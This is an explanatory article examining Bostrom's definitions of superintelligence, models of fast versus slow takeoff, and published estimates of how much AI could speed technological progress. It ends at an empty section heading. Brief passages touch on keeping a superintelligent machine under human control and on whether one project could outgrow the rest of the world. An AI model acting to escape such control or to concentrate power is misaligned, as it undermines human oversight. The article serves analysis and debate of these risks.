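# Superintelligence and the speed of technological progress: could AI fit a century of progress into a year?

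## What Bostrom means by superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence far beyond that of the best human minds. Writers now use the word almost entirely for machines, though its usual definition does not require a machine. That definition comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and began writing about the idea in the late 1990s. Bostrom argued that superintelligence might appear suddenly once machines reach roughly human ability, and that it would then speed up every other technology.

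The most demanding question about that speed-up is whether an AI that ran its own laboratories and factories could produce in one year the technology that would have taken people a hundred years. The answer depends on how capable the AI is and on how long experiments, construction and human decisions take.

### The definitions of 1998, 2003 and 2014

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and the definition left open whether it would be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. He granted that they can manage things no single person could, but argued that they are not intellects and that they do worse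 than one human brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

In the 1998 paper, Bostrom also describes what he calls "weak superintelligence," an intellect with roughly human abilities that runs much faster than a human mind. If a machine matched a human mind and its hardware then doubled in speed every eighteen months, it would reach this point after a few doublings.

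In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom worded the definition a little more strongly, requiring an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains. He also excluded IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, because it was good only at chess and, he remarked, not vastly better than the best humans even at that. He again excluded the scientific community, this time explaining that it is not an intellect because its parts are not closely enough integrated.

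The most often quoted definition comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which tentatively defines the term as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. The book's chess example is a different program, Deep Fritz, which fails to qualify only because it is narrow. Bostrom does allow the term for superhuman ability in a single area, provided the speaker names the area. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human engineers at engineering, whatever its other abilities. Such a machine might transform technology without meeting the general definition.

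None of these versions contains a number. Bostrom never says how much "greatly" or "vastly" means, and his comparison shifts slightly, from the best human brains to "humans" and then, a chapter later in the book, back to the best current human minds. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats his thin account of what intelligence is as the biggest problem with the book's argument. The complaint has some force for a question about rates, because a definition without a quantity can't yield a figure for how many years of progress would fit into one.

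### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 book splits the notion according to how an intellect might be superior. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as the original did. At 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. (The arithmetic is about right: eight hours times a million is 913 years of thinking without a break.)

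To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the outside world would seem very slow. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a friend's dropped teacup drift toward the carpet for several hours. This overstates the time, since a fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds and would seem to take 75 minutes. But thinking faster would not speed up the cup's fall, a chemical reaction or the growth of a plant. Bostrom infers that a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or else with extremely small tools, because small limbs can move faster than large ones. He mentions a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for robot bodies 7 millimetres long that would move at 260 times normal speed, which is still almost forty times slower than the mind.

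Bostrom adds in an endnote that an emulated human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of years of subjective time. With a fixed number of neurons, it would also eventually have to forget one thing to learn another. He thinks designers of artificial intelligence might avoid both problems.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with the real Earth's communications technology and a million times its population. If at least one in every 10 billion people has the talent of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once, and Bostrom expects it would develop new ideas and technologies "at a furious pace". A 50% rise in the world's population would fall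 far short of his threshold, which he defines relative to the early twenty-first century. The human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and humanity may already be close to superintelligent by the standard of that time.

Quality superintelligence, the hardest form to picture, is a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". With no examples to study, Bostrom argues by comparison. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than human brains, but because their brains are built differently, they lack complex language and can hardly plan for the long term. A quality superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom suspects that a larger number of less intelligent minds often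 cannot make up for such a gap. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced it.

The best form depends on the task. Speed helps with long sequences of steps, and having many minds helps with work they can divide up. Quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other two couldn't. Over time, though, any of these systems could develop the technology to build the others, so Bostrom treats their eventual reach as equal.

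The collective form is hard to reconcile with what Bostrom wrote in 2003. MegaEarth has only the coordination technology of the real Earth, so its scientific community would be a million times larger but no better able to hold a conversation. MegaEarth would fail the 2003 test because it is not integrated enough, yet it qualifies in the book. Two changes of wording help explain this. The definition of the collective form refers to a "system", while the general definition refers to an "intellect". Integration has also become a matter of degree. Bostrom describes MegaEarth as loosely integrated and says that such a system could become a single mind if its members coordinated ever more closely. Today's scientific community still does not count, but now because it is part of the present baseline, which it would have to outperform by a huge margin.

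Large organisations may already show something like superhuman intelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives aggregation as one way a group can outperform a person, as when a large accounting firm gets through more work than one accountant. But *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on this chapter of the book, points out that companies, governments and academic fields are slow compared with the people in them. An employee of the retailer Target can stop a shoplifter at once, while the company may have taken months or years to develop its procedures and incentives for dealing with shoplifters.

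Software might avoid some of this. Bostrom notes that operators could copy a program as often as their hardware allowed, that the copies could share one goal, and that a billion of them could pool what each had learned in the previous hour. Such a group would be much closer to a single intellect than any group of people, so the 2003 objection would be much weaker.

### Level, suddenness and technological effect

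Bostrom defines superintelligence only by its level of ability. People often use the label "Bostromian" to also mean a sudden arrival at that level and explosive progress in other technologies afterwards, but Bostrom kept these ideas separate. The 2003 paper lists sudden emergence and faster technological progress as separate points, and the 2014 book opens with a warning that it is "not a book about 'technological acceleration'".

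The argument for suddenness goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

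Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly. If each round of design took twenty years, all his premises could hold and the explosion would still last for generations. Predicting a sudden rise requires further premises about how long each round takes and how hard the next improvement is to find. The date of the first superintelligent machine doesn't determine the speed either. Good thought it more probable than not that one would be built within the twentieth century, in a line Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was wrong about the date but could still be right about what happens next. Bostrom also estimated speed and date separately. In 2003 he wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take "days rather than years", and in 2008, in a postscript to the 1998 paper, he put the chance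 of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

The claim about technology comes from another remark Bostrom made in 2003, that superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make. The phrase is Good's, but Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence would be better at research and development than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so progress in every other field would accelerate. He thought the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop any technology that people can now foresee, from molecular manufacturing to a cure for ageing.

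Many experts accepted that machines could reach superintelligence but doubted that it would happen suddenly. In the surveys that Bostrom reports in the book, their combined answers gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Bostrom warns that the samples were small, and he expects a shorter gap himself. Someone could also doubt that machines will ever reach human level, yet believe that one that did would become superintelligent within a week, because the claim about suddenness is conditional on reaching human level first.

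Technological progress can speed up without superintelligence. Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth therefore sped up more than a hundredfold twice, both times with ordinary human brains. One could call industrial society a collective superintelligence by Stone Age standards, and Bostrom partly agrees, but neither speedup required any individual mind smarter than a human. A very large workforce of merely human-level machines might likewise speed up technology a great deal.

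In 2003, Bostrom moved most quickly over the step from level of intelligence to technology, calling faster progress in all other fields an "immediate consequence" of intellectual superiority. But more thinking may not produce proportionally more discovery. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output barely changed. The commenter blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought earlier researchers had taken the easy discoveries, and said each publishable experiment in the field had been harder than the last. The thread does not include the underlying data, so the figure deserves little weight. Still, under either explanation, MegaEarth's million-fold population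 would bring much less than a million-fold increase in new technology.

In an endnote to his 2014 book, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence would excel at designing and modelling new structures, but that where modelling cannot replace physical experiments, its advantage may depend on access to the necessary equipment. An AI might go from human level to superintelligence in a week and then wait years for the result of a drug trial. Without a laboratory, it could fully meet the book's definition and still invent very little outside mathematics and software.

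## What it would mean to fit a century into a year

"A century in a year" can refer to different quantities, and a system could achieve one of them without the others:

- **Subjective time.** A mind does a hundred years of thinking in one calendar year.
- **Research labour.** AI systems do as much research in a year as all human researchers would have done in a hundred. The unit is the researcher-year, the work one human researcher does in a year.
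- **Technology.** The year brings the inventions that people would otherwise have needed a hundred calendar years to produce.

The question about laboratories and factories concerns technology, but people often support claims about technology with figures for thinking speed or numbers of researchers.

### Thinking time and research labour

One mind running at 100 times human speed would have a century of thinking time in a year, so it could follow a very long chain of reasoning. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An equally able mind at that speed would need less than four weeks. But in a year it would do only 100 researcher-years of work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the world has roughly ten million working researchers. Together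 they do that much work about every five minutes.

A million minds at human speed do a million researcher-years of work in a year, ten thousand times as much as the single fast mind. But none of them has thought for longer than a year, and adding minds may not help with problems where each step depends on the one before. The total is also fairly modest, since ten million human researchers do the same amount of work in about five weeks.

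Developers can gain some speed by running fewer copies of an AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that the computer chips of 2027 might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He suggested that a developer could instead run one million copies, raising their speed from about 5 times to about 100 times that of a human. The total labour would be roughly the same, or a little lower because fast copies use chips less efficiently, but each copy would get 100 subjective years per calendar year instead of five.

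### How much technology the labour buys

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, the pace of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power of 0.75, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A hundred times the effort for a year would therefore bring only about 30 years of progress. A hundredfold speed-up would take about 460 times the effort, and more as the year went on, because the easiest discoveries would be made first.

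They mention that this may be too pessimistic for AI. Some economists argue that about half of the apparent waste comes from a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession expands to include less talented people. Copies of an AI system would not get worse as their number grew.

Estimates for research on AI itself give much lower returns. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), imagine replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the labour by 900, but in their middle estimate AI software at first improves only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. Aschenbrenner expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make algorithms improve about 10 times as fast, and considers that estimate cautious. Both estimates assume that the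 researchers get no more computing power for their experiments. In the past, extra researchers usually brought extra equipment, which may partly explain why the historical returns look higher.

The measures can give very different results for the same scenario. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, described about a million superintelligent AIs thinking 50 or 100 times as fast as people. At 50 times human speed, each would get 50 subjective years in a year. Together they would do 50 million researcher-years of work, and adding the work of ten million human researchers would bring the total to six times today's. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, that would speed up technological progress a little less than fourfold. This leaves out the quality of the AIs' work, which Kokotajlo considers their biggest advantage because they would learn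 more from each experiment than the best human could. He also considers a million such AIs comparable to today's whole scientific workforce, arguing that a small number of the best researchers produce much of the research.

### Fast minds and slow experiments

The extreme case of subjective time is Bostrom's emulated mind, which does nine centuries of thinking in an eight-hour day. The mind could spend several human careers planning an experiment on fast-growing bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, but it would then have to wait about 38 years of its own time for them to divide once.

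The effect is milder at 100 times human speed, but more relevant here. To a mind running at that speed, a drug trial that follows patients for a year would seem to last a century. The mind could think about the disease for all that time before it got the results of that one trial.

A computer chip's clock speed is a misleading guide to how fast an AI thinks. A modern AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while the synapses in a brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, and people sometimes infer from this that AIs think enormously fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short online post, explains that a single tick is too short for any useful computation. On one widely used chip, even fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks.

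A better method is to time AI systems on tasks that people also do, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He estimated that AI systems at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, or 10 to 100 times human speed. He added that larger models had tended to slow AI systems down, that better chips had tended to speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

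A factor of 100 in thinking speed is therefore quite realistic, while Bostrom's factor of a million is far above anything Amodei measured. Further speed may not help much anyway. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI researchers' speed rises from about 20 to 90 times human speed, and Kokotajlo thinks going beyond that would hardly help. Their progress would then depend on their judgement about which experiments to run and on the computing power available.

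### The last century in ten years, or in one

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Political events speed up too, so the Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours.

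This is a speed-up factor of 10. At a factor of 100, the century would fit into 1925. Pilots would cross the Pacific in late January, and astronauts would reach the Moon in mid-June. The first atomic test would come just over three weeks after the discovery of fission, and the Second World War would last about as long. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in about three hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and institutions would not speed up with technology. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. To picture the mismatch for a century of progress in a decade, they suggest keeping the century at its normal length and supposing that everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. For a century of progress in a year, it would be ten minutes a day.

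*The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Kokotajlo's description of a hundredfold speed-up from the point of view of someone left behind. A person lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years. The first year covers the century from 1520 to 1620, and Henry VIII's break with Rome comes in February. The story assumes that crops, ships and building sites also move 100 times faster than the observer, which a forecast would have to establish. Fast AI minds would share a world with crops and building sites that still ran at their normal speed.

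Some fields of research would speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

### Choosing a baseline

A speed-up factor compares progress with some normal rate, and the choice of rate can change the answer greatly. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the average rate of the past century and suppose that it would have continued until 2125. In their model, they measure technology by total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and equipment. They assume it grows by 1.25% a year, which would multiply it by about 3.5 over a century. Productivity would have to grow by about 13% a year to fit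 that increase into ten years, and by about 250% to fit it into one.

That steady 1.25% has required more and more research. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. If it has grown at that rate to reach today's ten million, the past hundred years took roughly 250 million researcher-years. Another hundred years of the same growth would take about 12 billion. "A century's worth of research labour" could therefore mean either amount. The larger is about 50 times the smaller, and it is the relevant one for the technology of 2125. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, the baseline would also be slower, so the same inventions would represent more years of progress.

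Years of older history are an even less reliable unit of progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who advised the funder Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in February 2026 that there was a "pretty good chance" of "10,000 years of progress rather than 25" by 2050. The ratio of those numbers, 400, overstates the speed-up relative to modern progress, because Cotra was comparing the coming change with all the change since people lived as hunter-gatherers, and most of those years brought very little. She puts economic growth at perhaps 0.1% a year around 3000 BC, compared with about 2% now in the most advanced economies. A thousand years at the old rate produce about as much growth as fifty at the modern rate, so her 10,000 years would amount to far fewer modern years.

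Another choice is whether to count inventions when someone works them out, when they first function or when people widely use them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. A superintelligence might do Tsiolkovsky's calculation in a moment and still need years to build the rocket. Proof that an invention works can also come late. Amodei thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but notes that people might not know by then that it had succeeded.

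Productivity figures reflect only technology that people use. MacAskill and Moorhouse define progress much more broadly, to include scientific and other intellectual advances, so their model leaves out much of what their thought experiment describes. A proof of a great theorem might count as a major advance but have no effect on productivity for decades. For productivity to rise by 250% in a year, businesses would also have to adopt the century's inventions within that year, which is much harder than inventing them.

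The result also depends on whether one averages across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology could advance by a century on average with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced far enough. They admit in a note that such an average is an imperfect guide to productivity, because an industry that becomes very efficient may shrink as a share of the economy.

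Progress in one field can also depend on progress in another. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel imagined asking a million superintelligences in the 1960s to cure cancer. If the cure depended on simulating a cell in detail, they would first have had to repeat some forty years of progress in computer chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, replied that there may be several routes to a cure and that the AIs would look for the one with the fewest obstacles.

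Many people avoid these choices by using economic growth as the measure. They reason that growth ten times as fast would compress a century of progress into a decade. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, described forecasts ranging from AI adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to the economy growing by 1,000% a year or more at its peak.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, objects that gross domestic product (GDP) may be a poor guide to when particular technologies arrive. A hundredfold rise in world GDP would not by itself show whether anyone could upload a brain or build machines atom by atom. Measured GDP might even grow more slowly during full automation, while growth looked explosive in every ordinary sense. In a milder example from Cotra's interview, electricity, television and computers changed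 daily life enormously without showing up as a rise in the long-run growth rate.

Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology and estimating how long AIs would need to build it, given stated assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control. It found only one public example of such an estimate, for energy production. This method would give a separate answer for each technology instead of a single speed-up factor, but the answers would be much easier to check.

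For an AI with its own laboratories and factories, the most useful standard is whether its working inventions after one year would match, across most major fields, what a still-growing human research workforce would have produced over the next hundred years. Requiring those inventions to be in general use would measure both the AI's abilities and how quickly people buy and accept new things. Counting only ideas would make the laboratories and factories irrelevant.

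### Published estimates

The best-known estimates measure different things, and two of them concern only AI.

| Source | What it measures | Claim | Speed-up factor | AI progress only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Efficiency of AI algorithms | Ten years of progress in one year or less | 10 or more | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden | Overall AI progress | About 60% likely to fit more than 3 years into one, and about 20% likely to fit more than 10 | More than 3, possibly more than 10 | Yes |
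| Amodei | Biology and medicine, including neuroscience | 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10 | About 10 | No |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology in general, on average | A century in a decade or less, more likely than not | 10 or more | No |
| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | Overall change in the world by 2050 | A good chance of "10,000 years" in 25 | Not comparable | No |

None of these sources makes a case that technology in general could advance 100 years in a single year. Even for AI software, which needs no factories or clinical trials, Davidson and Houlden rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless there is a major change in how AI works.

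Some writers leave room for a factor of 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a century in a decade may be an understatement, and that the achievements of the past thousand years might then be a better comparison. Epoch AI quotes Cotra's argument that superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light within a year or two. That could imply a factor well above 100, depending on how long people would have taken. Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has tried to work out how hard such things are to build.

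Kokotajlo compared the problem to sending modern people back to the Roman Empire with a general idea of the Industrial Revolution but no practical skill in building its machines. Industrialisation took roughly 2,000 years without them. The speed-up would be tenfold if they could bring it about in 200 years and a hundredfold if they could do so in 20. He said he didn't know which was more likely.

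Amodei is "very skeptical" of a century of progress in a year, at least for biology. Yet he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten, an average factor of 100 to 200. The two views are consistent because he expects a delay that no amount of intelligence can remove, since researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment several times, one round after another. If each round took two years, no project could finish even one in the first year, however many projects were under way. Over ten years each could complete five rounds, and with enough projects running side by side, the total might reach a thousand years' worth of progress.

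## Whether the rise to superintelligence would be sudden

A century of technological progress in one year is easiest to imagine if superintelligence appears abruptly, while technology is still advancing at its usual rate. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that going from human-level AI to a full superintelligence "with revolutionary applications" would take "days rather than years", so his estimate covered technology as well as ability. He reasoned that this step looked much easier than getting from the AI of that time to human-level AI, but his paper contains no calculation to support the estimate.

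Bostrom was vaguer in the article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). He wrote that human-level machine intelligence was very likely if science kept advancing, and that superintelligence would come "shortly thereafter". The full argument is in the fourth chapter of his book from the same year.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. He models all of them with one equation:

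rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes.

Bostrom expects optimization power to rise after machines reach human level, at first because their new abilities will attract interest and investment. Later the system reaches what he calls the crossover, after which its own work produces most of its further improvement. Each gain in ability then adds to the effort behind the next.

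Recalcitrance changes differently along each route to higher intelligence. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises what he expects of each. Better diet and public health soon bring diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement would become easier as methods improved and then harder again, and each generation would still need time to grow up. Organisations are very hard to improve, since an enormous effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Brain emulation would probably become easier after the first human-level success, because programmers could then edit software instead of scanning brains.

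Bostrom thinks AI's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, could be very low. Researchers might be missing only one insight, a machine that could read well might quickly absorb everything on the internet, and its owners might be able to buy much more hardware.

### A worked example

Suppose that human-level ability is 1, superintelligence is 100, and a system at human level improves by 1 unit a year. The two ability levels are arbitrary, since nobody has a scale on which one mind is 100 times as intelligent as another.

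If people supply a fixed amount of effort and recalcitrance is constant, the system keeps gaining 1 unit a year and needs 99 years to reach 100. If the effort is instead proportional to the system's own ability, the system improves fifty times as fast at level 50 as it did at level 1. Its ability then grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months and reaching 100 in 4.6 years.

Recalcitrance may also change along the way. If *I* stands for ability and recalcitrance grows as *I* to the power *a*, the equation for a self-improving system becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*^(1−*a*). The results depend heavily on *a*:

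| Source of effort | Recalcitrance | Type of growth | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed amount | Constant | Linear | 99 years |
| The system itself | Constant (*a* = 0) | Exponential | 4.6 years |
| The system itself | Rises with the square root of ability (*a* = 0.5) | Slower than exponential | 18 years |
| The system itself | Rises in proportion to ability (*a* = 1) | Linear | 99 years |
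| The system itself | Falls in proportion to ability (*a* = −1) | Hyperbolic | Just under 1 year |

When recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the two effects cancel, and the machine takes as long as people would have taken, even though it does all the work itself. When recalcitrance falls, the growth rate keeps rising. The system needs six months to get from 1 to 2 but only about a month to get from 10 to 100, and the formula gives infinite ability at the end of the year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls it a strong assumption that such hyperbolic growth would be sustained. In finite natural systems, obstacles usually slow such growth long before it nears infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

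None of these cases takes only days. To fit the exponential case into a week, ability would have to double about every 25 hours, so improvement would have to start about 240 times as fast as in the example. A fast takeoff therefore requires the system to be improving extremely quickly already when it reaches human level.

### Grace's reconstruction of the argument

Bostrom never sets out his argument as a list of premises, so Grace did it for him, adding some assumptions that the chapter seems to use but does not state:

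1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. The recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimization power will increase after that point.
4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay about as high until crossover.
5. If the ratio is high before crossover, either growth will be explosive or crossover is close.
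6. Human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster as the AI's own ability grows.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. AI at crossover will therefore become superintelligent within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

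Grace did not think the argument holds. Even if it does, its conclusion is weaker than the 2003 estimate, because "minutes to years" includes both fast and moderate takeoffs. Bostrom concludes in the book that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, but that a slow one remains possible.

### How near is crossover?

Grace considers the fifth step, from a high ratio to explosive growth or a nearby crossover, the most controversial. She uses Google to illustrate the difficulty. Google's staff might spend only 0.5% of their working time searching the web, so if its engineers made searches 10% faster, the staff would save 0.05% of their time and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. Google would be near crossover only if a 10% improvement in all its products made its staff nearly 10% more productive.

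More money and attention may not bring crossover much closer. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but Grace found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines throughout. This is one example, and she did not investigate the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that a surge of investment in AI must produce a similar surge in results.

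Unlike a search engine, AI could eventually do all of its developers' work. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people are improving a system, and its contribution is proportional to its ability. A single copy at human level would add a thousandth to their effort, and it wouldn't reach crossover until it was 1,000 times as able as a person. If its owners could run 1,000 copies, crossover would come at human level. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips of 2027 might run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, which suggests copies would be plentiful. The premise that crossover is near therefore looks much stronger for AI than Grace's example implies, provided "human level" means human level at every part of AI research. If the AI could do only most of the work, people would still set the pace of the rest.

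### Would recalcitrance stay low?

Grace doubted that large amounts of text and hardware would still be unused when the first human-level AI arrived. She asked why a system that could read extremely fast would not have read most of the internet while it was becoming intelligent. Later events support her on text. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text well before those models approached human ability, and by 2026 Genewein and colleagues listed a shortage of high-quality training data among the possible obstacles to further progress. They think developers may get around the shortage with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations or in the real world, but the computing power to produce it costs money.

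Grace made the same point about hardware, arguing that if it is cheap and useful, a project will probably be using a lot of it already. This fits the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. But some spare capacity would remain, because training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training finished, the developer could use the same chips to run a great many copies, which could produce a large one-time increase in the supply of researchers within a day.

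The idea of a single missing insight is harder to test in advance. A commenter on Grace's post objects that someone could claim any unfinished project is missing just one insight, and that this rarely turns out to be true on a large scale. The history of AI software is also evidence against the idea. The computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition system fell about threefold a year over the following decade. Genewein and colleagues attribute such gains largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs.

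There is some weak evidence that AI gets harder to improve as it advances. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The comparison proves little, because gains have to shrink as systems approach the maximum score of 100%. El Louadi also argued that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement, but that was in November 2025, before the acceleration of 2026.

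Genewein and colleagues use a broader measure called effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. They multiply 1.5-fold annual growth in computing power per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in investment and threefold growth in software efficiency, and round the result down to tenfold a year. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year, but if each equal step in ability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability rises by only one step a year. They think either could be true, or anything in between, so the premise that recalcitrance will not grow much remains open.

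### Could one project outgrow the world?

The economist Robin Hanson, whose growth estimates Bostrom uses, debated fast takeoff at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson later reviewed Bostrom's book and, as Grace notes, criticised the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

Hanson regards intelligence as an average of many separate abilities, each of which depends on its own well-developed parts. A project would have to improve thousands of these parts, and he sees no single way to improve them all. The rest of the world would also be improving its software, using similar feedback loops. If the project sold its discoveries, its rivals could use them, and if it kept them secret, it would lose the income it needed to grow. Industry similarly took thousands of inventions by people in thousands of places, though Hanson suggests that someone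 in the year 1000 who had heard it was coming might have pictured one blacksmith forging it and then ruling a city with it.

The evidence since 2014 for Hanson's view is mixed. AI software has improved through many small changes, which fits his view. But developers have also found that training larger models with more computing power improves many abilities at once, which comes close to the single source of broad improvement he thought didn't exist.

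Hanson doubts that one project could leave everyone else behind, but he accepts that smarter machines might greatly speed up the growth of the whole economy. A century of progress in a year would be just as remarkable if ten thousand companies produced it together. His objection therefore matters much less for the speed of technology than for who would control it, and for whether a single AI could have enough laboratories and factories to produce that progress alone.

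### The charge of circularity

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), from the same series as the essay that faulted Bostrom's account of intelligence, argues that his arguments for a fast takeoff are circular because each scenario seems plausible only if some crucial part of it already happens fast.

One of these scenarios concerns a system with two parts, whose performance always equals that of the better part. Suppose one part is at level 10 and barely improving, while the other is at level 1 and doubling every year. For a little over three years, the system would make almost no progress. Then the second part would overtake the first, and the system's performance would start doubling every year. This would surprise people who had watched only the overall performance, but the second part had been improving at that pace all along. The charge is fair in this case, because the scenario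 can produce a takeoff in days only if the second part was already improving that fast.

The charge is weaker against Bostrom's argument that the gap between a dull person and a genius is small on the full scale of possible intelligence. The essay replies that the gap's small size is no evidence of how long AI would take to cross it. A commenter objects that distance and time should be at least somewhat related, which seems right. If AI took decades to climb from insect level to the bottom of the human range, it might cross a narrow human range much faster, though that could still take a year or two.

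The author also finds it absurd that research could take AI from clearly below human level to clearly above it in days, because only human-level minds can do the work until machines match people. But Bostrom's takeoff starts at roughly human level, so most of that work would already be done. The essay's stronger objections are that many algorithms do not run much faster on more hardware until someone finds a way to divide up their work, and that a mind with many specialised parts would need a lot of trial and error before the parts worked well together. Such work could easily take long enough to rule out a takeoff in days, but it would have to take much longer to rule out one in months or years, which Bostrom also considers likely.

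### A continuous takeoff

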